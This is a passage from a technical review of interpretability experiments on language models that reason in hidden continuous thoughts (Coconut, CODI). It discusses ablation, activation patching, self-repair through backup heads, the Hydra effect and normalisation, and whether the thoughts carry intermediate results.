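The third and fourth thoughts lost their influence here, as they did in the restoration test. The earlier thoughts still held the receiver's own value. The swap is a useful addition even so, because it compares two ordinary problems. Doubling x2 always gives an odd competing value, 2·s2 − 1, so the restoration test covers only half of the possible competing values. When x2 is 25, doubling it also gives the model an input of 0, which is outside the normal range.

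To confirm that competition is the cause, researchers could patch the third thought into the run with the doubled x2 and block the answer position from accessing any other thought. If competition is the cause, most of the lost accuracy should return, even though the same patch recovers nothing when the answer position can access the other thoughts.

### Could the thoughts have carried the finished answer?

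The swap alone cannot rule out answer leakage. The donor and the receiver share x3, so a patched thought would produce 42 whether it carried the donor's intermediate value, 13, or the donor's final answer.

The failed restoration after doubling x3 can. In the clean run s2 is 5 and the answer is 36, while in the corrupted run s2 is still 5 and the answer is 21. The two possibilities predict different results when researchers copy a clean thought into the corrupted run:

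| What the clean thought carries | Effect of the patch | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge value, 5 | Replaces a 5 with a 5 | 21 |
| The finished answer, 36 | Replaces a 21 with a 36 | 36 |

Recovery was 0%, as expected if the thoughts carry the bridge value.

This argument is strongest for the first two thoughts. Restoring them after the change to x2 had a large effect, so patching those positions can control the answer, and a finished 36 there should have produced a measurable effect. A zero effect is less informative for thoughts three to six, because patching them had no effect in the x2 experiment either. The 21s in earlier thoughts might have overridden a finished 36 in the fifth. The case against leakage in these later thoughts depends more on the probes, which could not find x3 in any thought. Computing the finished answer would have required x3, though a thought holding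 that answer might not have kept x3 in readable form.

The thoughts most likely passed on a finished bridge value, rather than x1 and x2 separately for the answer position to multiply. The x3 test doesn't rule out the second explanation, because x1 and x2 are the same in both runs. But when the thoughts were blocked, the answer position could still see x1 and x2 in the question, and accuracy was 3.8%. The readable s2 also supports a finished value.

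### Longer problems and prime moduli

With three steps there are two bridge values, s2 and s3. The model usually formed s2 in the early thoughts and s3 around the end marker, though in some training runs only s3 was readable. Restoring clean states after corrupting x1 or x2 worked mainly at the early thoughts. After corrupting x3 it worked best at the end marker, and after corrupting the last input it again worked best at the answer position.

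On problems with four or more steps, the model usually showed only the last one or two bridge values. Liang and Pan saw much the same pattern on 31-step problems when they gave the model anywhere from 1 to 20 thoughts. It remained when they removed the distillation penalty from training, but disappeared when they also removed the teacher's training on written steps.

Liang and Pan attribute this partly to the arithmetic. Multiplying by a number that shares a factor with 50 merges different values. For example, 7 × 10 and 12 × 10 both become 20 modulo 50, so whether the earlier value was 7 or 12 no longer affects the answer. An earlier value has no effect at all once the product of the later inputs is a multiple of 50. In a 31-step problem with random inputs, this happens to s2 about 98% of the time. Ablating s2 would then leave the answer correct even in a model that computed every step faithfully.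 A necessity test on an early step should therefore use only problems whose correct answer depends on that step.

Merging can't be the whole explanation, though. In a four-step problem, s2 still affects the correct answer about 89% of the time, but it no longer shows up in the model. Liang and Pan also point to the difficulty of the task relative to the model's size and training, which seems necessary to explain the change at four steps.

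When the modulus is a prime number, multiplication never merges values, and every earlier step still affects the answer. Liang and Pan trained models on sequences of up to 32 inputs and averaged accuracy over all lengths. CODI scored 44% with a modulus of 50, but only 8 to 9% with 41, 43 or 47. With a modulus of 41, the last bridge value was no longer readable on long problems, and no bridge value was reliably readable even on two-step problems. A model that wrote out its steps scored 100% with 41 and 91% with 47, but only 29% with 43, so the difficulty with 43 is not specific to hidden reasoning.

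Results for moduli 45 and 46 suggest that the speed of merging matters more than the share of inputs that cause it. Slightly more inputs merge values with modulus 46 (51%) than with modulus 45 (45%), but CODI scored 17% with 46 and 67% with 45. An earlier value stops mattering after an average of about 8 random inputs with modulus 45, but about 45 inputs with modulus 46, because 23 is the only input that supplies the factor 23. The sequences are shorter than 45 inputs.

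To check whether the pattern was specific to multiplication, Liang and Pan built a second task with 50 states and eight arbitrary functions that map one state to another. In restoration tests on two-step problems, clean thoughts again repaired a change to the first function, while a change to the last function needed a patch at the answer position. On five-step problems, the model showed the full chain of intermediate states when every function merged some states, only the late states when some functions did, and no reliable chain when none did. With two to four steps, it formed the chain even when no function merged states, so the failure on two-step problems with a modulus of 41 must have some further cause.

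## How later components compensate for an ablation

If the model still answers 7 after researchers ablate the second thought in the egg problem, the fourth thought may already have held a spare 12 in the clean run, which is redundancy. Or it may have computed a 12 only because the second thought no longer supplied one. This is self-repair, a change in later components that offsets part of the damage. The difference matters because researchers usually want to know what the model did in the clean run, and an ablation can trigger computations that the clean run didn't contain.

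### Direct and total effects

Components at the answer position add their outputs to the residual stream, so the logit of a token is roughly a sum of separate contributions. A component's direct effect is its own term in that sum. The total effect of an ablation is the whole change in the logit once all later components have responded. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between the two:

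self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE, where Δlogit is the total change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect on it. Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the logit. If an ablation removes that 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3, which means that the contribution from later components also fell.

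The gap does not show how later components compensated for the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy network whose output is y = x + f, where x comes from one component and f from a later one. If f always equals −x, the later component erases x, and y is 0 with or without the ablation. If f is 0 in the clean run but replaces x after the ablation, y keeps its original value. Ablating x has a total effect of zero in both cases, but only the second involves a backup.

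### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the first known example of self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated all three together, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%. They searched again for influential heads in the ablated model, found others doing the same job, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of the eight had closely resembled name movers even before the ablation, so redundant heads and backups aren't clearly distinct here.

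*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) measured which heads compensated for the same ablation. Two heads that normally lower the correct name's score accounted for 39% of the compensation. One of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10), lowers the score of a word that earlier layers already predict and that has appeared in the text, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", this head suppresses it less. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more when the name movers stop.

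### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model, the 32-layer Chinchilla 7B, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In one example, ablating the attention at layer 18 made the attention at layer 20 contribute more. They named this self-repair the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones.

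Late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the model's preferred token, and they also compensated for the ablation by lowering it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The MLPs' share grew with depth, and at layer 23 they provided almost all of the response.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, encourages backup components to form. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a general explanation, because Chinchilla compensates for ablations even though it was trained without dropout.

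### Normalisation and anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They found self-repair in many later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction.

Some of the repair came from a routine scaling step. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream shrinks it, so S falls to S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

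Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′, the ratio of the normalisation scale before ablation to the scale after, is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough guide. The change in scale also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small model, S fell on 91% of the tokens studied when the replacement came from other text, and on all of them when it was zeros.

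Individual MLP neurons accounted for some of the remaining compensation. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7x in response to the head's output, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron among the 11,008 in the final layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different texts.

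Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. They also suggested, more speculatively, that many layers refine a provisional answer, and that a later head performs a task whenever an earlier head hasn't. As evidence, they note that the backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation.

### Ablation as a dose

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that self-repair has a common explanation. In their account, later components respond to the ablated component's signal in a fixed proportion, whether that signal is normal, weak or reversed. An ablation reveals this existing response rather than causing a reaction to the damage itself.

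The researchers tested whether four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, could judge statements as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, and the researchers kept the 478 to 598 pairs that each model judged correctly. In every model, one or two neurons, which they called the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the verdict, measured by the logit difference between "true" and "false".

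Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. If m is the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a, the researchers can set the neuron to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where λ is the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the clean value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Any replacement value v therefore corresponds to some dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

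For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that m is 4. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which is well past a full swap and weakens the correct verdict. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of 2, which reinforces the correct verdict by strengthening the signal for "false". Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average if the reference set is balanced, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude on individual pairs.

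At each dose, they measured the contribution E of individual later units, mostly MLP neurons. They replaced a unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin for the correct verdict fell. A positive E means that the unit supports the verdict, and a negative E that it opposes it. They then fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

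The intercept, own, is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ measures how that contribution changes with the core's signal. Units with a negative γ are counterweights, which contribute more as the core's signal weakens, while units with a positive γ are relays, which pass on the core's signal and contribute less as it weakens.

For one neuron in Mistral, the line describing its contribution on true statements has an intercept and a slope of about −0.40 each. The line predicts a contribution of −0.80 in the clean run and 0 after a full swap, close to the measured −0.77 and +0.02. An ablation study would show a rise of about 0.8, which researchers might call compensation, although the neuron has only stopped contributing against the verdict.

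### How well the dose law fits

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them on new runs at ½ and −½. Of the 81 later units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The 68 units follow the law only in the sense that their slopes are nonzero, since the test does not check whether their responses are linear.

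The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. But those doses lie between the fitted ones, where many smooth curves would predict well. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, after adjusting for measurement precision. The result therefore supports a gradual response but not an exactly linear one. For most units, the line also fits poorly beyond a full swap, where the response levels off.

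The experiment covered one task and one answer token. The researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical. They found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because deleting a component tends to shrink the residual stream, while swapping a value doesn't necessarily do so.

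Ahmad and colleagues then returned to GPT-2 small and applied graded doses to two of the three name movers. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven had a reliable slope and a roughly linear response. All seven were counterweights, and five were backup name movers. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next.

### What the dose account leaves unexplained

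The dose account fits copy suppression and anti-erasure well. In both, a component already opposes the output in the clean run, and an ablation upstream reduces that opposition.

Backup heads can also fit the dose account, though less obviously, because a head with a negative slope need not oppose the answer in the clean run. Suppose a head has an intercept of 0.13 and a slope of −0.13. It contributes nothing in the clean run and 0.13 once the core's signal is gone, as a backup should. Under the dose account, this head is still a backup, but it responds gradually, so it should also contribute on ordinary prompts where the name movers are weak.

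The account also does not cover the effect of normalisation when researchers delete a component, or two of the backup heads in GPT-2, which had no measurable slope. Ahmad and colleagues did not test the layers of Chinchilla, and they accept that some components might have no connection to the core's signal in the clean run and become active only after damage. Their result explains a substantial part of self-repair in the settings they tested, but it does not replace the earlier accounts.

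### Letting later thoughts respond or freezing them

None of these experiments involved a chain of hidden reasoning steps, so applying their results to one requires inference. The self-repair formula does not carry over directly, because a thought has zero direct effect on the answer's logits, however much the answer depends on it. Only components at the answer's own position can add to those logits, and a thought comes earlier in the sequence.

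Researchers could instead ablate the second thought in two versions: a responsive one, in which the model recomputes thoughts three to six, and a frozen one, in which those thoughts keep their clean values. The expected results depend on how the fourth thought gets its 12, assuming that no other thought holds one:

| Fourth thought | Later thoughts frozen | Later thoughts respond |
|---|---|---|
| Always computes its own 12 from the question | Answer survives | Answer survives |
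| Copies the 12 from the second thought | Answer survives | Answer fails |
| Computes a 12 only if the second thought lacks it | Answer fails | Answer survives |
| Never holds a 12 | Answer fails | Answer fails |

The frozen test shows whether the other clean thoughts are enough to produce the answer without the second one, while the responsive test shows whether the model can still reach the answer. Losing the answer in the frozen test but not in the responsive one indicates self-repair.

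The size of the repair is the responsive result minus the frozen one. If the logit difference is 5 in the clean run, 1 with frozen thoughts and 4 with responsive ones, the later thoughts repaired 3 of the 4 points lost. A negative value for the repair would mean the damage spread through the later thoughts.

Li and colleagues used the responsive version, so self-repair may account for some of the low flip rates they found in larger models. Frozen runs on the same problems would help measure how much it contributed.

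The answer position can still compute when the thoughts are frozen. If it can multiply the 3 and the 4 itself, the model will still produce the answer in every row of the table unless researchers also block that position from reading those numbers.

A frozen run also combines an altered thought with later thoughts that the model computed from the original one, and this mismatch could cause a failure. As a control, researchers could replace the second thought with one from another problem that has the same bridge value, 12. If the model still answers incorrectly, losing the 12 can't be the reason.

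### Graded and repeated ablations

A single complete ablation compares only two points, so it cannot distinguish a gradual response from a sudden one. In a graded version, researchers would move the second thought in stages from its value in the egg problem towards its value in a problem with 3 rows of 3 eggs, and measure the fourth thought's contribution at each stage. A steady fall would suggest that the fourth thought copies from the second. A steady rise would suggest that the fourth thought already depends on the second in the clean run, while no change followed by a sudden jump would suggest a backup that switches on.

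This would be harder to interpret than the true-or-false experiment. A vector halfway between those for 12 and 9 might encode a 10 or an 11, or nothing the model can use. Ahmad and colleagues note that with more than two possible values, the same intervention can have a different effective strength for each component that reads it.

A second ablation can reveal a backup that seems unimportant in the clean run. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the clean run, 5 without the fourth thought, 4 without the second and −3 without either. The fourth thought's importance rises from 0 to 7 when the second is removed. The interaction measure I, which is negative when steps can replace each other, is −7. Ahmad and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gong and colleagues that searches for backup components in much the same way.

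One compensating component can also mask another's response. When Ahmad and colleagues swapped only the name movers in GPT-2, the response of head 11.10 was curved and had no reliable slope. When they also fixed head 10.7 at its swapped value, the response of head 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled, because head 10.7 had been absorbing most of the change.

Wang and colleagues looked for backup heads missing from their proposed circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then comparing the results. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave similar results in both. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the full model's original value, so the circuit still lacked something that the model could use.

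The fourth thought can become more important without itself changing. It may have held the 12 throughout, with the answer position relying on it only after the second thought lost its copy. Researchers could test this by ablating the second thought and freezing only the fourth at its clean value. If the answer is still correct, the fourth thought did not need to change. If the answer is wrong when the fourth thought is frozen but correct when it is free to change, the change in that thought was part of the repair.

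## Both tests on models trained to reason in hidden states

Aswal and colleagues ran both tests on the same latent reasoning models, removing all the thoughts in one experiment and patching thoughts between problems in another. Their main results come from versions of GPT-2 with six thoughts. They trained separate versions for arithmetic and ProsQA, and tested them on 1,319 GSM8K problems and 500 ProsQA puzzles, respectively.

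### Controls for the feedback loop and the curriculum

Either Coconut's feedback loop or its staged curriculum could explain what researchers find in its continuous thoughts, so Aswal and colleagues trained two control models, each with one of the two changed.

The pause-token model keeps the curriculum but can't use the result of one thought as the input to the next. It has the same extra positions before the answer, but each one receives a learned vector that is the same for every problem. The model can still compute at these positions, because attention brings in information from the question.

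Ordinary Coconut trains on one stage of its curriculum at a time. The perturbed version keeps the loop but switches to a different stage in 30% of training steps.

The logit lens found correct intermediate results in the controls too. On arithmetic, it found one at 62.1% of the pause-token model's thought positions, compared with 45.4% for Coconut and 41.5% for CODI. Even a GPT-2 that had only learned to write out its steps scored 28.2% when the researchers forced thought positions on it.

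On the puzzles, Hao and colleagues saw Coconut's probabilities narrow towards the right path from one thought to the next, and took this as a sign of search. Aswal and colleagues checked how often the model's top-rated candidate was on a path to the right answer. For Coconut, this rose from 63.8% before the first thought to 92.9% after the fourth, although the later figure covers only the deeper puzzles. For the pause-token model, which doesn't feed thoughts back, it rose from 65.1% to 97.3%, so the narrowing doesn't depend on feeding them back. For the perturbed variant, which does feed them back, it fell from 90.7% to 70.9%.

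### Accuracy with and without thoughts

The table shows accuracy, in per cent, when each model used its thoughts and when the researchers removed them all.

| Model | Puzzles, with | Puzzles, without | Arithmetic, with | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Perturbed Coconut | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

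Only the perturbed variant lost noticeable accuracy on the puzzles. Coconut lost most of its accuracy on arithmetic, though the unfamiliar format may have caused some of that drop, as it may have with early stopping.

Aswal and colleagues also report how many individual problems changed from right to wrong, which is the better measure of necessity. Without its thoughts, Coconut failed 391 (83%) of the roughly 470 arithmetic problems it solved with them. The share was 54% for CODI, 27% for the pause-token model and 18% for the perturbed variant. The comparison between Coconut and the pause-token model is the most useful because they had the same curriculum. The feedback loop seems to have made Coconut more accurate on arithmetic and much more dependent on its thoughts.

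### Patching one thought or all of them

For the sufficiency test, the researchers patched clean states into an opposing context, one layer at a time. They reported the result from the best layer, so the results are somewhat inflated. Their KL-based recovery score measures how closely the output returns to the model's original output, whether or not the original was correct.

These recoveries for arithmetic come from dividing the average divergences that Aswal and colleagues published:

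| Model | Best single thought | All thoughts | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Perturbed Coconut | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CODI | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Pause tokens | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Coconut's thoughts moved the output most of the way back to the donor's, even though the receiving run's question supported another answer. Together with the ablation, this is good evidence that Coconut uses its thoughts for arithmetic, but it doesn't show that they carry intermediate results. The donor and the receiver were always different problems, so the thoughts could have carried a finished answer.

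Patching all six of Coconut's thoughts together recovered 0.69. Patching a single thought recovered about 0.4 at each of the first three positions, 0.35 at the fourth, 0.21 at the fifth and 0.07 at the sixth. The single-thought figures add up to 1.8, so the effects overlap. Several thoughts may hold the same information, or patching an early thought may change the later ones, as in Liang and Pan's modular-arithmetic model. The size of the overlap means little, though, because recovery measured by KL divergence isn't additive.

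The pause-token model's recovery of 0.43 is close to CODI's 0.48, so thought positions can carry information that affects the answer without any feedback loop. Extra positions to compute in may be enough to produce most of CODI's recovery, which a researcher who had patched only CODI might have credited to its way of reasoning.

On the puzzles, patching all of Coconut's thoughts recovered only 0.07, while patching the question recovered 0.90. The results of the two tests agree here, since the thoughts are neither necessary nor sufficient, at least against a competing question.

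The results changed when Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiments with a 1B Llama model. Coconut's arithmetic accuracy still depended on its thoughts, falling from 33.2% to 12.1% without them, but patching all of them recovered only about 0.20. The thoughts seem necessary but not sufficient to outweigh an opposing question. Patching them into a neutral context would show whether competition from the question is the reason.

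### A model that does better without its thoughts

The perturbed variant's arithmetic accuracy rose from 30.8% to 39.1% when the researchers removed its thoughts, which suggests that the thoughts were useless or harmful. Yet patching those thoughts into another problem recovered 0.64 of the original output, almost as much as for Coconut.

These results are compatible because the two tests used different standards. The ablation counted correct answers, while the patch measured a return to the model's original answer, right or wrong. Without its thoughts, the variant failed 74 problems it had previously solved and solved 184 it had previously failed, so at least 258 of its 1,319 answers (about 20%) changed. The thoughts clearly influenced the answers but often made them worse.

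In a third experiment, Aswal and colleagues left the thoughts in place but removed from each one the directions to which the model's loss was most sensitive. The variant's accuracy fell to 9.9%, lower than with no thoughts at all. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 28.9%.

Its training may explain this, though nobody has tested that explanation. Coconut's curriculum begins with examples that contain no thoughts and a full written solution. If the variant kept seeing such examples when it switched stages, removing its thoughts may have prompted it to write out its steps. Its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% scored by the GPT-2 trained to write its steps. The Llama results also fit this explanation. The Llama version of the variant scored 51.7% with thoughts and 49.4% without, and the Llama model trained to write its steps scored 53.3%. Reading the variant's outputs would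 show whether it wrote out its steps. If so, the ablation compared hidden reasoning with written reasoning, and the variant did use its thoughts but could replace them with written steps.

### Why amplified directions are weaker evidence

Aswal and colleagues also tried to steer the models by amplifying those sensitive directions. They calculated how the loss would respond to small changes in each thought, then kept the smallest set of directions that accounted for 95% of this sensitivity across problems. If h is a thought and h_B is the part of it that lies in those directions, the altered thought is

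h′ = h + (α − 1)·h_B

An α of 0 removes that part, 1 leaves the thought alone and 100 makes the part a hundred times larger.

On the puzzles, removing the part left Coconut's accuracy at 98.0%. Doubling the part changed no answers, multiplying it by 10 changed 0.2%, and multiplying it by 100 changed 34.4%, compared with 1.2% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the thoughts have a graded influence on the answer and that the model does not simply bypass them.

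Later layers respond to particular directions at these positions, since the size of the change alone does not explain the difference from the random directions. The sensitive part made up only about 2.6% of the thought's length, so the largest amplification made it 2.6 times as long as the whole original thought. A random set of the same number of directions, about 12 out of 768, would hold about 12% of the length on average. Amplifying that part would change the thought much more, yet it had almost no effect.

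This result is still weaker evidence than a successful patch. A patch copies a state the model itself produced and succeeds only if it restores a particular output. The amplified thoughts were far outside the range the model normally produces, and any change of answer counted as a success. The researchers also chose the directions because they affect the loss, so amplifying them enough was likely to have some effect. The result shows that a thought could change the answer, but not that the thoughts the model normally produces contain anything that does.

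The random control was also harmful in some models. At the highest amplification, random directions changed 94.4% of CODI's arithmetic answers, compared with only 40.0% for the sensitive directions, and both results are probably signs of damage.

### A transplant that changed few answers

Researchers can copy every thought from problem A into a run on problem B and score the result in two ways. They can measure how far the output moves towards A's answer, which tests whether A's thoughts are sufficient to produce it. They can also check whether the model still gives its original answer to B, which tests whether it needs thoughts from B.

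*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reports such a transplant in a study of Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, although it doesn't identify the model behind these figures:

| Intervention | Answers changed | Directional score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | not reported |
| Transplant another problem's thoughts | 2.5% | 48.3% |
| Transplant another problem's written steps | 95.0% | 30.0% |

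The paper concludes that transplanted thoughts push the model towards the donor's answer, and that they encode "robust and transferable reasoning trajectories". Its evidence for this is the directional score, which it never defines. It also doesn't give a chance level or a control, such as the score for an unrelated wrong answer.

The score can't be the share of problems on which the model switched to the donor's answer, because only 2.5% of answers changed. It might be the share on which the donor's answer became more likely. Chance would then be around 50%, so 48.3% would be no evidence of transfer. But the 30.0% for written steps would be odd, since text that works through the donor's problem should make the donor's answer more likely.

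The 48.3% may be the share of changed answers that matched the donor's. That would be well above chance for arithmetic, where a random change rarely produces one particular number. But only 2.5% of answers changed, so the donor's answer would have transferred on only 1.2% of problems. The same calculation for written steps gives 28.5%, more than 20 times as often. On either reading, the figures do not support the paper's claim that thoughts transfer reasoning plans better than text does.

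The transplant is a more informative test of necessity than removal. The model kept 97.5% of its answers when given another problem's thoughts, so it seldom needed the thoughts from its own problem. Removing the thoughts changed four times as many answers, which suggests that much of that effect came from the missing positions rather than lost information. Wei and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same pattern in RoT.

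The paper also reports that small edits to an early thought changed up to 24.1% of answers. The most effective edit followed the gradient that makes the correct answer more likely. It has the same weakness as the amplified directions, because the edit itself introduced information about the answer and the original thought may not have contained any.

The transplant had a small effect, whereas recovery was 0.69 in the GPT-2 version of Coconut. The two results use different measures, but the models may also behave differently. Recovery fell to 0.20 in the 1B Llama, and Li and colleagues found lower flip rates in larger models.

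### The claim that thoughts are placeholders

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* that Coconut's thoughts are "uninterpretable placeholders" that encode no real reasoning. They trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to use five thoughts, then swapped thoughts between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For comparison, they swapped written steps in the same way.

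Replacing the models' hidden-state thoughts with those from another question changed accuracy by between +0.9 and −3.4 percentage points and changed 8 to 23% of answers. Replacing written steps with those from another question lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points and changed 53 to 75% of answers. The models' answers evidently depended much more on the written steps.

However, the models had learned to use thoughts on PrOntoQA, not on exam questions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's latent models needed almost no thoughts on PrOntoQA. This training gives a model little reason to put useful facts about history or medicine into its thoughts, so the experiment provides little evidence about Coconut models tested on the task they learned. The comparison with text is also uneven, because written steps may state a conclusion that the model can copy.

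Zhang and colleagues also claim that Coconut encourages shortcuts. They trained a model on exam questions for which option C was correct about 75% of the time. When this model made a mistake on a balanced test, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model trained on the original questions. But both models used Coconut, and without a model that learned from the same biased questions by writing out its steps, the experiment can't show that Coconut's thoughts caused the shortcut.

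### Interchangeable thoughts in a chess model

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) compared six conditions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to explain and choose chess moves. The model used four thoughts. Kshirsagar ran the tests before and after reinforcement learning, which trained the model by rewarding legal moves and good ones. The table shows the percentage of legal moves on 100 positions.

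| What fills the thought positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One average vector for all positions | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing, with a shorter sequence | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

An average vector or noise worked as well as the real thoughts. Only replacing the thoughts with zeros caused a collapse, as in Monet, probably because the model had never received such an input. With 1,000 positions, the small losses from removing the later model's thoughts became statistically significant, but replacing them with the average vector or noise still had no detectable effect.

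Kshirsagar also found that the thoughts barely differed between boards, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. This alone doesn't rule out that the thoughts carry information about the board, since two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of that length. But using the average vector removed any such difference, and the model was no worse at finding legal moves.

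A model can change its moves without changing its legal-move rate, though. When noise replaced the thoughts, the earlier model changed its move on 18% of boards and the later one on 9%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which also made the later model's legal-move rate differ between two evaluations (61% and 58%).

There may also have been little hidden reasoning for the tests to find. The model chose the best move only 9 to 10% of the time, about as often as it would have by picking legal moves at random. Its thoughts replaced only the first two of five sections of written analysis. It still wrote the other three before moving, and could have recomputed there anything missing from the thoughts.

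Similar results have led to the opposite conclusion about another model. Kshirsagar describes a study that tested Switch, an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons partly in hidden states, on maths problems it had solved using those states. Replacing the states with zeros cut accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping the hidden steps cut it by 19.0 points, and replacing the states with random vectors of the same length cut it by 9.5 points. The researchers concluded that the hidden steps help the model solve the problems. The 9.5-point loss is the best support for this because it is the least likely to come from an unnatural input. The corresponding loss in the chess model was zero.

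### Shallow models that need their thoughts

In *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach asked whether a thought can hold several candidate answers at once (superposition). They fine-tuned GPT-2 with Coconut on ProsQA. It scored 99.0% with six thoughts and 96.6% when given only the question. The logit lens showed that the final answer was already the leading candidate before the model produced any thoughts. The researchers concluded that the model computes the answer while processing the question and then copies it through the thoughts.

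They also trained models of different depths from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles:

| Accuracy (%) | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5 | 96.2 | 80.7 | 61.6 |
| Without thoughts | 13.8 | 16.0 | 62.8 | 63.0 |

The shallow models depended heavily on their thoughts, while the 12-layer model didn't need them at all. This may be because each link between categories takes some depth to follow, so a 2-layer model can't follow several in one pass and has to continue in its thoughts, while a 12-layer model can follow more of them as it reads. In the shallow models, the readouts also showed the correct next category alongside wrong alternatives, as expected under superposition.

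However, the drop to 13.8% may overstate how much the models depend on their thoughts. Training taught them to name the first category on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on, so without any thoughts a model might name an early category instead of the final one. The 12-layer model also did much worse than the shallow ones when both used thoughts, so it may have learned the task poorly as well as in a different way. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not patch thoughts between puzzles, so their experiments don't show whether the shallow models' thoughts are enough to determine the answer.

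Still, these results count against a general claim that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders. Some models trained with Coconut needed their thoughts and others didn't, depending on depth and training.

### Unused or replaceable

Aswal and colleagues object that an ablation can't distinguish a model that ignores its thoughts from one that uses them but has another way to reach the answer. This is the redundancy problem again. Coconut scored 97.8% on the puzzles when run without thoughts, but it may still use them when they are available.

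The objection is weaker against a swap. When researchers insert a thought from another problem, the usual place holds a wrong value, so a model that normally relies on that value should often answer wrongly. If the answers stay the same, that is better evidence that they did not depend on the thoughts. The MMLU experiment, the transplant and the average vector in chess are therefore more persuasive than removal alone.

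A swap can still miss a modest contribution. In an invented example, the question adds 5 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer and the thought adds 1, for a total of 6. If a swapped thought subtracts 1 instead, the total falls to 4 and the answer stays the same. The model used the thought in both runs, but a count of changed answers would not include this problem. Measuring the logit difference on each problem would show the drop from 6 to 4.

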